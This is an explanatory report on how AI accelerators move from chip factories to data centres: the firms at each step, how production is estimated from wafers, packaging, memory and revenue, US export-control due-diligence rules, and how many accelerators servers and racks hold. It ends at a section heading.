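# AI hardware from chip to data centre: who builds, sells and hosts it, and how it can be tracked

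## The steps from chip to data centre and the firms at each

AI hardware is the equipment companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models: specialised chips, the servers that hold them, and the buildings that supply power and cooling. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, but it owns no chip factory and appears to sell only a minority of the finished servers. Other firms, often in different countries, make, assemble, resell, own, house and rent out the equipment. A chip may pass through five or six firms before anyone runs a model on it.

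In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, estimated that the world's cumulative stock of AI chips had the capacity of more than 15 million H100s. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Both figures will be higher by now.

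Governments have started to care where this hardware goes. The United States requires licences for many exports of the more powerful chips. Since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted some remote use of them under "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the November 2026 rule), an interim final rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Anyone who has to comply with such rules, enforce them or judge whether they work needs to know what the equipment is at each step, who has it and what records it leaves.

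### From silicon to building

A chip factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Compute dies do the arithmetic and need very fast memory close by. A packaging plant therefore mounts one or more compute dies next to stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in a single package. The finished package is an accelerator, which is the unit to count.

A product name does not always refer to the same unit. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units, after their original use). In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell-generation GPUs outside China. Epoch AI points out that he counted the two dies in each package separately, so the number of accelerators was three million.

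An accelerator usually sits on its own small circuit board, forming a module. A larger baseboard carries several modules and links them. A server combines the baseboard with ordinary processors, memory, storage and network cards. Nvidia's newer rack-scale systems have slide-in compute trays instead of separate servers, and the customer buys the whole rack as one machine. One such system, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 accelerators. A fast network links many racks in a data centre into a cluster, which can work on one job.

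| Step | Object | Who typically makes or holds it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | One piece of silicon cut from a wafer | Foundry, to a designer's order | Production lot, wafer order |
| Accelerator | Compute dies and HBM in one package | Foundry or OSAT, then the designer | Packaging and test records, serial number |
| Module or baseboard | One accelerator on a small board, or a board linking several | Designer and its contract manufacturers | Serial number, designer's invoice |
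| Server or compute tray | Accelerators with processors, memory and network cards | ODM or OEM | Serial number, invoice, customs entry |
| Rack | Servers or trays in one frame, sometimes sold as one machine | ODM or OEM, then the buyer | Invoice, customs entry, delivery note |
| Cluster | Racks on one fast network | Hyperscaler, neocloud or AI developer | Asset register, user accounts, billing records |
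| Data centre | Building with power and cooling | Hyperscaler or colocation company | Building permit, power contract, lease |

Firms keep most of these records for business reasons, to trace a faulty batch or to get paid, but regulation has been adding to them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for companies that make and package chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires those companies to have a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless it treats the designer as "approved" or "authorized", so they have to establish whose design they are making. The United States also raised tariffs on certain semiconductors in January 2026, which gives customs a reason to ask about chip performance. The tariffs use the same performance thresholds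 as that month's export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

At the last step, BIS now expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### The firms

A designer, such as Nvidia, works out a chip's circuits and sells the chip under its own name. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* calls a designer without factories "fabless", and uses "systems company" for a firm such as Google that designs chips mainly for its own services.

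The foundry manufactures dies to other companies' designs. TSMC, of Taiwan, dominates this step. The OECD cites a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99% of the world's AI accelerators are made with TSMC technologies. An OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company) packages and tests dies for other companies. ASE Group is one of the largest, although TSMC now does much of this work itself for accelerators.

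Servers come from two kinds of company, though the distinction between them is blurry. An ODM (original design manufacturer), such as Foxconn, designs and builds machines that another firm sells under its own brand or that a cloud company buys directly. An OEM (original equipment manufacturer), such as Dell, sells servers under its own brand. These firms' share of the trade is uncertain. Epoch AI relies on a 2023 article's estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia itself brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling or selling the rest.

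The next companies in the chain run or house the machines. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. Colocation companies, such as Equinix, rent out space, power and cooling to tenants that bring their own hardware. CoreWeave is also a tenant, since it leases buildings from data-centre landlords such as Applied Digital.

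A tenant rents a room in a data centre and owns the machines in it, while a cloud customer rents the use of someone else's machines and may never learn their serial numbers.

These roles describe what a firm does in one transaction. A firm can have several roles, and two firms can share one, as with Google's accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). According to Epoch AI, Google designs the high-level architecture, while Broadcom, another chip designer, does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. Google then buys the TPUs from Broadcom, uses many of them itself and rents others to cloud customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. TSMC's orders for these chips may well be in Broadcom's name, so an investigator who searched only for Google's name could miss them.

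### Five questions

An account of computing power has to answer five questions:

- How many accelerators exist?
- In what machines are they?
- Who owns them?
- Where are they?
- Who uses them?

Firms at different steps can each report the same accelerators, so it is easy to confuse the number sold with the number owned, housed or used. In a hypothetical order for 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each, the designer sells 8,000 accelerators to an OEM, and its invoice names the OEM. The OEM sells the finished servers to a neocloud, and a second invoice names the neocloud. The neocloud ships the servers abroad, which produces a customs entry, and installs them in a building leased from a colocation company. It then rents them all to an AI developer, whose name appears only in the user accounts. The OEM can now truthfully announce 8,000 accelerators sold, the neocloud 8,000 owned, the colocation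 company 8,000 housed and the developer 8,000 in use. Adding these figures together would count each accelerator four times and give a total of 32,000.

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2024, quoted in *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, attributes about 19% of total revenue to one unnamed "indirect customer" that bought mainly through system integrators and distributors. Microsoft seems to be the main candidate, but the report does not confirm this. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's own cloud service runs mostly on hardware that Nvidia sold to others and then rented back, so Nvidia is the seller and user of that hardware but not its owner.

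Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for sales, owners, data centres and users. *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers ownership, and *AI Chip Users* warns that the computing power a developer uses is distinct from what it owns. None of the four datasets is organised by which machines the accelerators are in, which matters to an inspector who has to find and count them.

The number of AI chips that exist depends on what counts as existing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many accelerators customers have received and could install, whether or not they are running yet. It does not explicitly subtract retired ones. A count of accelerators running today would be lower.

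### Why hardware is thought easier to track

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the standard form of the argument that governments can track AI by tracking its hardware. They credit Tim Hwang with an earlier, less detailed treatment in 2018. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power, and they claim that computing power has four properties the other two lack.

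Large-scale AI computing is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. For example, Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. With eight accelerators per server, the cluster needs 2,500 servers. Each server draws 10.2 kilowatts, for a total of 25.5 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. A data centre that houses such a cluster needs permits and a power connection.

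Computing power is excludable, because anyone who wants to use a chip must either have it or rent it from its holder, who can cut off access at any time. It is also rivalrous, meaning that capacity one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. By contrast, once data or algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

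AI hardware can be quantified by counting chips and looking up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with only a handful of firms at each of several crucial steps, so a few sets of records cover nearly everything made.

All this supports only the claim that hardware is easier to track than a file. Files are hard to track, and each of the four properties has problems in practice.

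Detectability is probably the weakest. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs in it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, go further, advising regulators to follow the chips and their supply chain rather than rely on a search for secret buildings. They argue that covert sites may be hard to find, and that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many data centres, so no single site has to be conspicuous. Chips are also closer than buildings to what a regulator cares about, and they come from few places. Scher and Thiergart propose establishing where the chips are at one point in time, for instance by monitoring the factories, and tracking them continuously from then on.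 This seems right to the extent that the early records are good, but any later gap is hard to repair, because a chip that goes missing from the records in a reseller's warehouse has to be found again by the methods they distrust.

The owner of a cluster can count its chips exactly, but an outsider usually has to infer the number from revenue and prices, and most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two. It is even harder to measure how much the chips are used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that a cloud company's billing data typically include the type of accelerator, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn. These data cover only one provider and miss machines that a company runs for itself. Ansari also observes that the EU, US and UK schemes have all relied on developers' own figures for the computing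 power used to train a model, with no independent technical means of checking them.

The industry's concentration may not last. Ansari thinks the period in which a few manufacturers could make hardware-based controls work is already narrowing. The OECD reports that Huawei had an estimated 28% of China's accelerator market in 2025, against Nvidia's 54%. A count based on TSMC's records would miss every Huawei die made elsewhere.

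### Two units of computing power

Counting packages is not enough when a new accelerator does several times the work of an old one. Two other units are in common use, one legal and one statistical.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the unit in US export law. It is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

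TPP of an H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

The 1,979 figure is a "dense" rate, for calculations in which the chip works through every entry in a table of numbers. Makers also advertise a "sparse" rate, about twice as high, for tables in which the chip can skip half the entries. Using the sparse rate here would wrongly give a TPP of nearly 32,000, which is an easy mistake because that rate is often displayed more prominently.

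BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redefined the main class of controlled chips to include any with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The November 2026 rule applies the same unit to whole data centres, which may provide certain foreign companies with remote access to up to 12 million TPP without a licence. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s. This is close to the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from the news site TechCrunch.

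Researchers mostly measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents. To calculate these, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million.

The two units agree for many chips, because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed and leaves the product of the two unchanged. They can differ for other chips, because TPP uses the bit length that gives the highest product, while Epoch's measure uses only the speed at 8 bits. For example, a chip that performed 1,200 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits would have a TPP of 1,200 × 16 = 19,200, which is higher than the H100's, but it would count as only 1,200 ÷ 1,979, or 0.61, of an H100-equivalent. A chip that performed 2,000 trillion operations per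 second at 8 bits and 6,000 trillion at 4 bits would have a TPP of 6,000 × 4 = 24,000, about 1.5 times the H100's, but it would count as about 1.01 H100-equivalents.

Neither TPP nor H100-equivalents account for memory. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. It costs more and does some jobs faster, but the two chips score the same in both units. Epoch AI calls its own measure an imperfect proxy that rests on paper specifications. Export questions have to be answered in TPP because the law is written in it. Estimates of who has how much are easier to picture in H100-equivalents, but multiplying those by 15,832 to get TPP is reliable only for chips whose speed doubles each time the bit length halves.

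## Estimating how many accelerators the factories produce

Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes a count of the accelerators it makes, so outsiders estimate the number from the materials used to make them or the money earned from selling them. Almost every manufacturing step produces some faulty parts, and an estimate has to allow for those losses.

### How a factory makes an accelerator

A foundry starts with a round silicon wafer 300 millimetres across and builds up circuits on it in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a small rectangle of the wafer, moves along and repeats until it has covered the whole surface. Standard machines can expose a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits an ordinary die to 858 square millimetres.

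The H100's compute die measures 814 square millimetres, which left Nvidia almost no room to enlarge it. For the next-generation B200, Nvidia put two dies of about 800 square millimetres each into one package and linked them so closely that software treats them as one chip.

The foundry or a contractor tests the dies while they are still on the wafer, then saws them apart. Defects fall roughly at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. A die with a defect can still be usable. The full H100 design has 144 processor blocks, but Nvidia sells the server version with 132 switched on, so it can use dies with a few bad blocks.

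SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks, and TSMC joins them to the compute dies using its CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process. Machines place the dies and stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The plant then mounts the interposer on a substrate, the base that connects the package to a circuit board, and tests the finished accelerator. A packaging failure usually wastes good compute dies and memory.

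Interposers are also made on 300-millimetre wafers, and the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month. In a news report about AI chips, "wafers" may therefore mean wafers of compute dies or wafers of packages, which give very different counts of accelerators.

### From wafers to accelerators

The basic calculation is:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

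Die yield is the fraction of dies that pass their tests, and packaging yield is the fraction of packages that survive assembly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components data uses the same relationship in reverse to work out how many wafers a known number of accelerators required.

The number of dies per wafer is a matter of geometry. Epoch AI discards a 3-millimetre rim, which leaves a usable circle of diameter *d* = 294 millimetres. For a die of area *A*, a standard approximation is:

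dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the wafer's edge. For an 800-square-millimetre die, the formula gives 84.9 − 23.1, or about 62 dies per wafer. After allowing for the saw cuts, 60 is a reasonable round number.

For an order of 1,000 wafers of B200 dies, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Input | Running total |
|---|---|---|
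| Dies on the wafers | 60 per wafer | 60,000 dies |
| Dies that pass | 70% die yield | 42,000 dies |
| Pairs of dies | 2 per package | 21,000 packages |
| Packages that survive | 90% packaging yield | 18,900 accelerators |

The 70% die yield comes from the middle of Epoch AI's range for advanced processes, 50% to 85%. The 90% packaging yield is an assumption. Epoch AI estimates a yield of 95–99% for the older form of CoWoS, used for the H100, and a somewhat lower yield for the newer form, used for the B200. With the same die yield and a packaging yield of 97%, 1,000 wafers would make about 40,700 H100s, more than twice the number of B200s.

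The easiest mistake is to forget that a B200 needs two dies, which doubles the estimate. Epoch AI's dies-per-wafer parameter already accounts for the number of dies in each package, so dividing it by two again gives half the right number.

Outsiders rarely know the number of wafers either, so they have to infer it from the foundry's revenue. Suppose a foundry earned $17.5 million from wafers for B200s. The table shows how many accelerators this would mean at the bottom, middle and top of Epoch AI's price range for 5-nanometre wafers, assuming a 90% packaging yield.

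| Price per wafer | 50% die yield | 70% die yield | 85% die yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19,000 | 12,400 | 17,400 | 21,100 |
| $17,500 | 13,500 | 18,900 | 23,000 |
| $16,000 | 14,800 | 20,700 | 25,100 |

The highest count is about twice the lowest, and most of the difference comes from yield. Foundries guard their yields closely, so this uncertainty will probably remain.

### Counting TSMC's wafers

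TSMC reports its wafer revenue by generation of manufacturing process, which the industry names in nanometres. Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer to get the number of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers and $10.08 billion from 5-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 and $17,500 a wafer, those revenues imply about 400,000 and 576,000 wafers. Epoch AI then assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity for these processes, which gives world totals of about 445,000 and 640,000. The B200 counts towards the 5-nanometre wafers, although TSMC markets the chip's process as 4-nanometre.

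Epoch AI's price range for a 3-nanometre wafer would give 471,000 wafers for the quarter at the low end, $17,000, and 364,000 at the high end, $22,000. To estimate what designers spend on components, Epoch AI uses a lower central price of about $19,000, which would give about 422,000 wafers.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that TSMC shipped 385,000 3-nanometre wafers in the same quarter, so Epoch AI's figure is 4% higher. In the first three quarters of 2025, Epoch AI's figures were higher by 13%, 6% and 11%. Epoch AI suspects the gap arises because it assumes a fixed price per wafer, while the real average changes with the mix of customers and process variants. If SemiAnalysis' count of 215,000 wafers for the first quarter is right, TSMC's revenue of $4.87 billion implies an average price of about $22,650, slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range. Either wafers cost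 more than Epoch AI thinks, or SemiAnalysis' count is too low. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about yield.

A bigger problem is that most of these wafers are not used for AI. If TSMC had used all 576,000 of its 5-nanometre wafers for B200s, it would have made about 10.9 million in three months, whereas Nvidia had shipped about three million Blackwell accelerators outside China by late 2025. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment use the same processes, and Epoch AI thinks that Apple alone probably takes more 3-nanometre wafers than the four largest American AI chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) together. It estimates that those four used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025. Total wafer output therefore gives only a very loose upper limit on the number of accelerators.

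### Counting from packaging and memory

Packaging capacity gives a tighter upper limit because AI chips use most of it. TSMC does not disclose this capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end figures from industry reports and assumes steady growth between them. In those reports, CoWoS capacity rises from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. A straight line between the midpoints gives about 202,000 packaging wafers for the last quarter of 2025.

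Epoch AI estimates how many packages fit on a wafer by laying out the compute dies and the HBM stacks, which measure 11 by 11 millimetres each. A B200 has eight stacks, so its dies and memory cover about 2,570 square millimetres, not counting any gaps, and perhaps 15 packages fit on a wafer. At a 90% packaging yield, 202,000 wafers would make at most 2.7 million B200s, a quarter of the limit set by compute dies.

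Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market in dollars by dividing a memory maker's HBM revenue by that firm's estimated market share. It then checks the quarterly results against annual totals of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. The quarterly results depend heavily on the estimated share. If a firm has $2 billion of HBM revenue, a 20% share implies a $10 billion market and a 25% share implies an $8 billion one. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than any single quarterly estimate.

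Its estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is $11.2 billion. A B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM and its successor, the B300, carries 288. At an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte and a 90% packaging yield, that much memory would supply 3.5 million B200s but only 2.3 million B300s. Both chips have two large compute dies and would need about the same amount of packaging. In this example, production is limited by packaging for the B200 and by memory for the B300.

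According to Epoch AI, the four American designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 84% in the fourth, as TSMC expanded. Their share of the world's HBM rose to 97% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, so for now HBM supply may give the best upper limit on production.

HBM figures can also provide useful evidence of purchases by companies outside the model. In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers' chips accounted for only 64% of the HBM that Epoch AI thinks the industry supplied, leaving about $2.65 billion unexplained. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling before US restrictions took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about seven million stacks that month alone, enough for 1.75 million accelerators with four stacks each, as in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The unexplained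 share fell to 15% the next quarter. The remainder also includes unused capacity, partners' stocks and errors in the model, so it is not a count of Chinese purchases.

### Counting from revenue

The third method starts from the designer's accounts. For its sales dataset, Epoch AI takes the revenue of the relevant business segment, splits it among chip models and divides each model's share by an estimated price. In a hypothetical quarter with $30 billion of accelerator revenue, an average price of $30,000 gives one million accelerators, while a price of $40,000 gives 750,000. The split between models matters most when a new generation is replacing an old one, because the accounts do not show how many of each the company sold.

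An investigator can learn from revenue, but not from wafer totals, which designer sold the chips and roughly when. However, revenue excludes chips that a company has made but not sold. In April 2025, new US restrictions stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI converts this to 600,000–700,000 accelerators, which matches other reports. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. These chips had used up wafers, packaging and memory, but a count based on sales would have left them out.

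Epoch AI derives its component figures from its chip sales data, so they are not an independent count of accelerators. It adds unsold stock to the number of chips sold and works out how much silicon, packaging and memory those chips must have needed. If the result were well above what the factories could supply, the sales estimate or the supply estimate would be wrong. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI finds almost no chance that the four designers' demand exceeded the CoWoS supply and about a 5% chance that it exceeded the HBM supply. The sales figures pass this test, but they would also pass if they were somewhat too low.

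Comparisons with other analysts' estimates are also fairly reassuring. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For AMD in 2025, the figures are 55,000 and 52,000. Epoch AI also cites agreement with the industry site SemiWiki on AMD's share of CoWoS, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch AI's capacity figures are partly based on SemiWiki.

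The wafer method is the least exact for an outsider, but it would be the most exact for an inspector with access to a foundry's production records, which show the designer, the number of wafers and the actual yield. Without such access, revenue seems the best starting point, with packaging and memory setting limits on the estimate.

### Lags and inventory

An accelerator sold in one quarter may contain parts made in the previous quarter. Epoch AI assumes the foundry finishes the compute dies 10 weeks before the sale, and that packaging, which uses up the HBM, begins 8 weeks before the sale. The plausible ranges are 8–14 weeks for the dies, 6–10 for packaging and 8–16 for HBM.

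A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the dies, or 77%, to the previous quarter and the rest to the quarter of sale. It assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of sale. If a designer sold 300,000 accelerators between January and March 2026, the foundry would have finished the dies for about 231,000 of them in 2025, and packaging would have begun on 200,000 that year.

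In another analysis of the same four designers, Epoch AI assumed a 16-week lag for compute dies. It found that the designers used about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, rather than 10%, and over 90% of CoWoS capacity, rather than 87%. The two calculations differ in several other ways, but the comparison gives an idea of how much such choices matter.

Sales data also arrive too late for the most recent quarter, since many of the chips in production at the end of 2025 went on sale in 2026. For Nvidia, Epoch AI fills the gap with the company's inventory in late January 2026, which stood at $21.4 billion:

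- $3.8 billion was raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up about half of the part that belongs to AI accelerators.
- $8.8 billion was unfinished work. About 70% of these chips had probably entered packaging, and the rest were still bare dies.
- $8.8 billion was finished goods, including the unsold H200s.

Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of the total inventory value to data-centre GPUs, in line with their share of revenue, and divides that amount by the cost of making each chip. Companies record inventory at cost, so dividing by the selling price would greatly undercount the chips. For example, Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make, so 700,000 of them would be recorded at about $2.4 billion. Dividing that by a selling price of, say, $30,000 would give only 80,000 chips.

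Epoch AI had AMD's sales results for early 2026, which already include most of the chips that were unfinished in December. To avoid counting those chips twice, Epoch AI leaves out AMD's unfinished work and adds only completed chips that remained unsold, plus some memory. Google and Amazon have their chips made through partners, whose inventories do not appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheets, so Epoch AI extrapolates from the two companies' earlier chip volumes.

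### Packaging as a checkpoint

Foundries and packaging companies have records that outsiders lack, and they handle a chip before anyone can install it in a server. The US government has made them responsible for checking what they make.

Until 2025, official guidance was that foundries should be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) concluded that smaller chips could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and pay an OSAT to build it into a more powerful package that the foundry never saw. Foundries could not always check the design, because contracts may forbid them to analyse the design file and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file.

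The January 2025 rule uses criteria a factory can check. It covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. A foundry or OSAT that exports or transfers such a chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a, the entry on the US control list for the most powerful AI chips, and that it is meant for data centres. The presumption does not bind later sellers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the rule's term for the foundry is "front-end fabricator".

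There are three ways to rebut the presumption, and the November 2026 rule narrowed two of them:

| Who vouches for the chip | Condition | Change since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | It is "approved" or "authorized" | None |
| Foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries, and attests to the transistor count | Not available for designers in listed countries |
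| OSAT | It is on the approved list, packages the chip and attests to the transistor count | Not available for designers in listed countries |

Approved designers have passed a review by US agencies. The original list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries (A:1 and A:5). Neither it nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. It also has to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reports to the US government each quarter with the product names and the quantity sold.

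Authorised status was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, only designers that have applied for approval can hold the status, and they lose it 180 days after applying. A company that applied on the last day would have until 29 June 2027 to get approval.

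The quarterly reports cover authorised designers but not approved ones, so they omit Nvidia's and AMD's chips. They therefore don't provide the official count of accelerators that researchers want.

The foundry or OSAT must attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For a package without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The foundry or OSAT estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If the process fits 100 million, a 250-square-millimetre die counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit, but two of them in one package count as 50 billion, which is over it. The attestation therefore has to come from whoever does the packaging. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, so neither could meet the limit.

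The November 2026 change closed the two attestation routes for chips whose designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 (which include China and Russia), or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. National Law Review advises foundries and OSATs to screen their customers on both location and parent, since either closes the routes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the aim is to oversee companies that seek to use advanced chip factories in third countries. If the presumption stands, the licence requirement for chips from designers without approved or authorised status applies to every destination.

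Suppose a Malaysian company designs a 7-nanometre car chip with 20 billion transistors and no HBM, and ASE, an approved OSAT, packages it. Before 19 November 2026, ASE could attest to the transistor count and ship the chip without this licence. ASE's attestation no longer exempts the chip. The company cannot become an authorised designer because Malaysia is not in the eligible groups. Unless it becomes an approved designer, the foundry and ASE must treat the chip as a data-centre chip and apply for licences.

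### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) raised an objection about timing that seems hard to answer. When the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs an attestation from the OSAT before shipping it the wafers. The package does not exist yet, so the OSAT can only attest to a plan, and it depends on the foundry for the technical details. The association wanted BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved OSATs. An attestation after packaging would be more accurate, but it would reveal any problem only after the dies had left the foundry.

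It also asked whether "dummy" transistors count. Foundries add these non-working structures so that manufacturing steps affect the whole die evenly. The government's formula uses area and density, regardless of which transistors work, so on a plain reading it includes the dummies, which could push a chip near the limit over it.

The association also wanted exemptions for products it considers harmless: chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, a foundry's own test chips, and multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. If BIS insisted on a limit for shared wafers, the association proposed 600 dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. Six hundred dies would make only a small AI cluster, but a buyer could place repeated orders because the limit applies to each run, so BIS would also need a yearly limit.

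The association also argued that only the company that packages a chip can verify its transistor count, but the rule lets testing companies apply for approved status. This criticism looks fair, since some approved firms, such as Ardentec and Doosan Tesna, mainly do testing. The association asked BIS to extend approved status to subsidiaries, warning that foreign competitors would otherwise take the business. It represents the companies that bear the cost of the rule, but most of its points are about whether the checks work.

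The November 2026 rule has also drawn complaints about who can get chips made at all. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, reports that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the attestation routes. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are South Korean, and the article reports fears that the rule will harm them and Samsung's foundry. It also describes the evasion the US wants to stop, in which Chinese investors set up front companies in South-East Asia and split a design into pieces below the transistor limit.

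Holland & Knight cite Israel, whose designers of advanced chips cannot be authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a foundry should check the current text before turning a customer away.

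## Counting the accelerators in a server and a rack

After accelerators leave the packaging plant, records such as invoices, customs entries and press releases usually give quantities in cards, boards, servers or racks rather than individual accelerators, so a number means little without its unit. The table uses Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which has two compute dies in each package.

| 1,000 of these | Accelerators |
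|---|---|
| Compute dies | 500 |
| Modules or cards with one accelerator | 1,000 |
| GB200 boards | 2,000 |
| GB200 compute trays | 4,000 |
| Eight-accelerator servers | 8,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 racks | 72,000 |

The last figure is 144 times the first.

### The eight-accelerator server

The standard AI machine of the H100 years was a server with eight accelerators. Manufacturers still sell new versions of it: in November 2026 ASUS (2026) was offering two for the Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell. Nvidia sells complete servers under the name DGX. Nvidia lists these main parts for the DGX H100:

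- eight H100 modules and four switch chips, which sit on one baseboard and let every accelerator exchange data with every other
- two Intel host processors, which run the operating system and pass work to the accelerators
- eight network cards for traffic with other servers, and two more for storage and management
- a management controller, a small separate computer through which staff can monitor and restart the server remotely
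- six power supplies

Fans push air through the whole machine, which is 36 centimetres tall and weighs up to 130 kilograms. Only the eight modules count as accelerators. A record of "AI chips" that also included the switch chips and host processors would list 14.

Nvidia also supplies the baseboard, with its eight modules attached, to other server makers under the name HGX. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* describes one as a separate product, which Lenovo offers in its SR680a V3 server. An invoice could therefore list the server and the board on separate lines, and adding the two would count the same eight accelerators twice.

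Some servers take PCIe cards, which plug into a standard slot and usually carry one accelerator each. A buyer can leave slots empty, so the server's model number indicates only the maximum number of cards. Many of these cards, including the RTX PRO 4500 cards that ASUS offers in one server, use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, so an estimate based on HBM supply would miss them.

AMD's large accelerators use an open format, the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM), which any server maker can design for. A baseboard normally holds eight, so servers convert to accelerators at the same ratio as for Nvidia's. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies in one package, so converting dies to accelerators takes a different ratio.

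### Why the rack became the machine

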